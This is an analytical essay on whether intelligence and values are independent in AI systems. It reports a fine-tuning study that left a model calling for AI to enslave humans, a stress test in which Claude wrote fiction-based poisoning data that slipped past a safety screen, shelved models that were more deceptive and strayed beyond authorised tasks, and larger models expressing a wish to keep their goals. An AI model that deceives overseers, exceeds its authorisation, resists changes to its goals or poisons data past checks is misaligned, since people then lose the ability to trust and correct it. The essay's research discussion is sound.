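In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that real intelligence already contains values. Animals cannot calculate how each possible action would affect their survival. They have instead evolved quick reactions that stand in for that calculation, such as a dislike of bitterness that makes them spit out poisonous berries. People have many such reactions, which often conflict, and rely on them to recognize what deserves attention.

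Heylighen thinks an agent guided only by one overriding goal would face far too many possibilities to check each one against that goal. A language model avoids this problem by predicting plausible text, and it absorbs people's values along with their knowledge. If someone asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory, it will not suggest using human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

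Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same problem, arguing that an oracle needs goals. A similar reply applies to both arguments, because training can teach a system which possibilities to ignore without giving it values about people. Heylighen may be right that no simple goal could guide attention in the real world without help, but that help could come from knowledge about materials and machines, with no concern for human welfare.

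His argument is more persuasive as an account of what language models do by default. He also holds that these models have no autonomous goals, because their aims come from users' prompts and they have no body to keep alive. This agrees with much of porby's view. But he says their training documents are very unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft. Crime novels contain many such plans, and a model trained on them can produce similar ones if its context or later training makes them likely.

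### Changing a model's values by fine-tuning

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily later training can change a capable model's behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on thousands of examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The tuned model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In some of its answers, it said that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. The model did not change in this way when the researchers altered the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

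The tuned model lost its good behaviour but could still hold a conversation and write code. This supports the claim of possibility for systems as intelligent as today's models. It is also evidence against Heylighen's view that a model's knowledge and values are tied together, because a short period of training changed the model's values far more than its knowledge.

The experiment gives less support to the claim that a capable system can easily be given any goal. The model had already become capable through ordinary training before the researchers changed its behaviour. A system that had to learn everything while pursuing a harmful goal might have turned out less capable. Training on bad code also led the model to give bad advice, which suggests that values are linked and that developers cannot count on changing one without affecting others. The training may have made the model more likely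 to play a malicious character. In that case, the experiment would show that a predictor changes roles easily, not that it had acquired a lasting goal.

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported a related stress test at Anthropic. They told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but would pass a safety screen, and let it practise against the screen. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. Developers could therefore give a model bad values by training it on data that passed their checks. Both experiments were meant to explain how misalignment arises, and neither compared how hard it is to reach the same capability with different goals.

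### What happens to values as models grow

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models have more similar preferences. That would be expected if greater intelligence led to particular goals, but training could also explain it. The models learned from much of the same text, and their developers then trained most of them to be similar assistants. More capable models may have more similar preferences simply because they learned the same things more accurately.

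In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their general ability. This is partly because many such tests reward knowledge. A model has to understand a moral dilemma to give the expected answer, and a paperclip maximiser that wanted to pass would give that answer too. Some other results show the opposite. For example, Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed a stronger wish to keep their goals.

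Individual models also show that a capable system can behave badly. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. Claude Mythos 5 likewise behaved much worse than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulated security exercises.

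These cases refute the idea that a more advanced model is always better behaved, but they cannot show whether intelligence and values are independent, because developers choose both. A company that spends more on a model's capabilities may also spend more on aligning it, perhaps because the model will have more users or could do more damage. Capability and alignment scores would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

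Decisions about what to release can have the same effect. Suppose companies train 100 small models and 100 large ones, and 40 of each behave well. They release all the small models but only the large ones that behave well, so the public can test a group in which 40% of the small models and 100% of the large ones behave well. A researcher might conclude that size improves values, although large and small models were equally likely to behave well before the companies chose which to release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra removed the kind of model this researcher would need to see.

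### A fairer test

Researchers could get better evidence by training several copies of the same network towards different goals, starting each with the same data and the same amount of computing power. In a simulated town, some copies might learn to build as many houses as possible, others to protect a forest, and others to fill warehouses with paperclips. The rewards would have to be about equally frequent and easy to earn. Otherwise, the experiment would only show again, as Minecraft did, that rare or hard-to-earn rewards are harder to learn from.

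The researchers would then measure how well each system had learned skills that all the goals require, such as planning, arithmetic and predicting what the townspeople will do. A system might do badly because it did not care about the test, so they would pay each one in its own currency: a correct answer would earn houses for one system and paperclips for another. They could express the cost of a goal G as

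cost(G) = computing power needed with goal G / computing power needed with a reference goal

where both systems have to reach the same level of skill. A cost of 1.05 means that the goal takes 5% more computing power.

The trend as the networks grew would matter more than any single figure. If the figure for the paperclip goal stayed near 1.05, that would support the claim that intelligence is easy to combine with that goal, at least for networks in that size range. If it rose from 1.05 to 1.3 and then to 2, higher intelligence would be getting harder to combine with the goal. The researchers would need many runs at each size, because networks that differ only in their random starting points can get different scores. If those starting points alone gave scores a standard deviation of 2 points, ten runs per goal could not reliably detect a difference much smaller than 2 points.

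Arbital's story about the aliens suggests another comparison, between systems that learn to want paperclips for their own sake and systems that learn to want money and are paid for each paperclip. The strong form of the thesis predicts that the first group will make at least as many paperclips as the second. If the first group fell behind as the systems became more capable, wanting paperclips would itself be a handicap.

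To test Taylor's view and the argument from selection, the researchers would stop rewarding the original goals and train all the systems on new subjects, such as a more accurate physics of the simulated world. If the strong form of the thesis is true, the systems' goals should stay much the same. If Taylor is right, the goals would change, but how they changed would still depend on what they were originally. If the systems could also copy and modify themselves, the selection argument predicts that more and more of them would come to value intelligence for its own sake.

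None of these results could disprove the claim of possibility, since a failure to build one kind of agent does not show that nobody could. Small networks in a simulated town also cannot reflect on their goals as a superintelligence might. But researchers could easily add another group of systems that learn only to predict what happens in the town. This group would help test whether capability requires any goal at all, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open and the other groups cannot test. If the predictors matched the agents on the shared skills at every network size, those skills would not depend on having a goal. If the agents' lead grew with size, that would support Gwern's claim that agents become more intelligent than tools.
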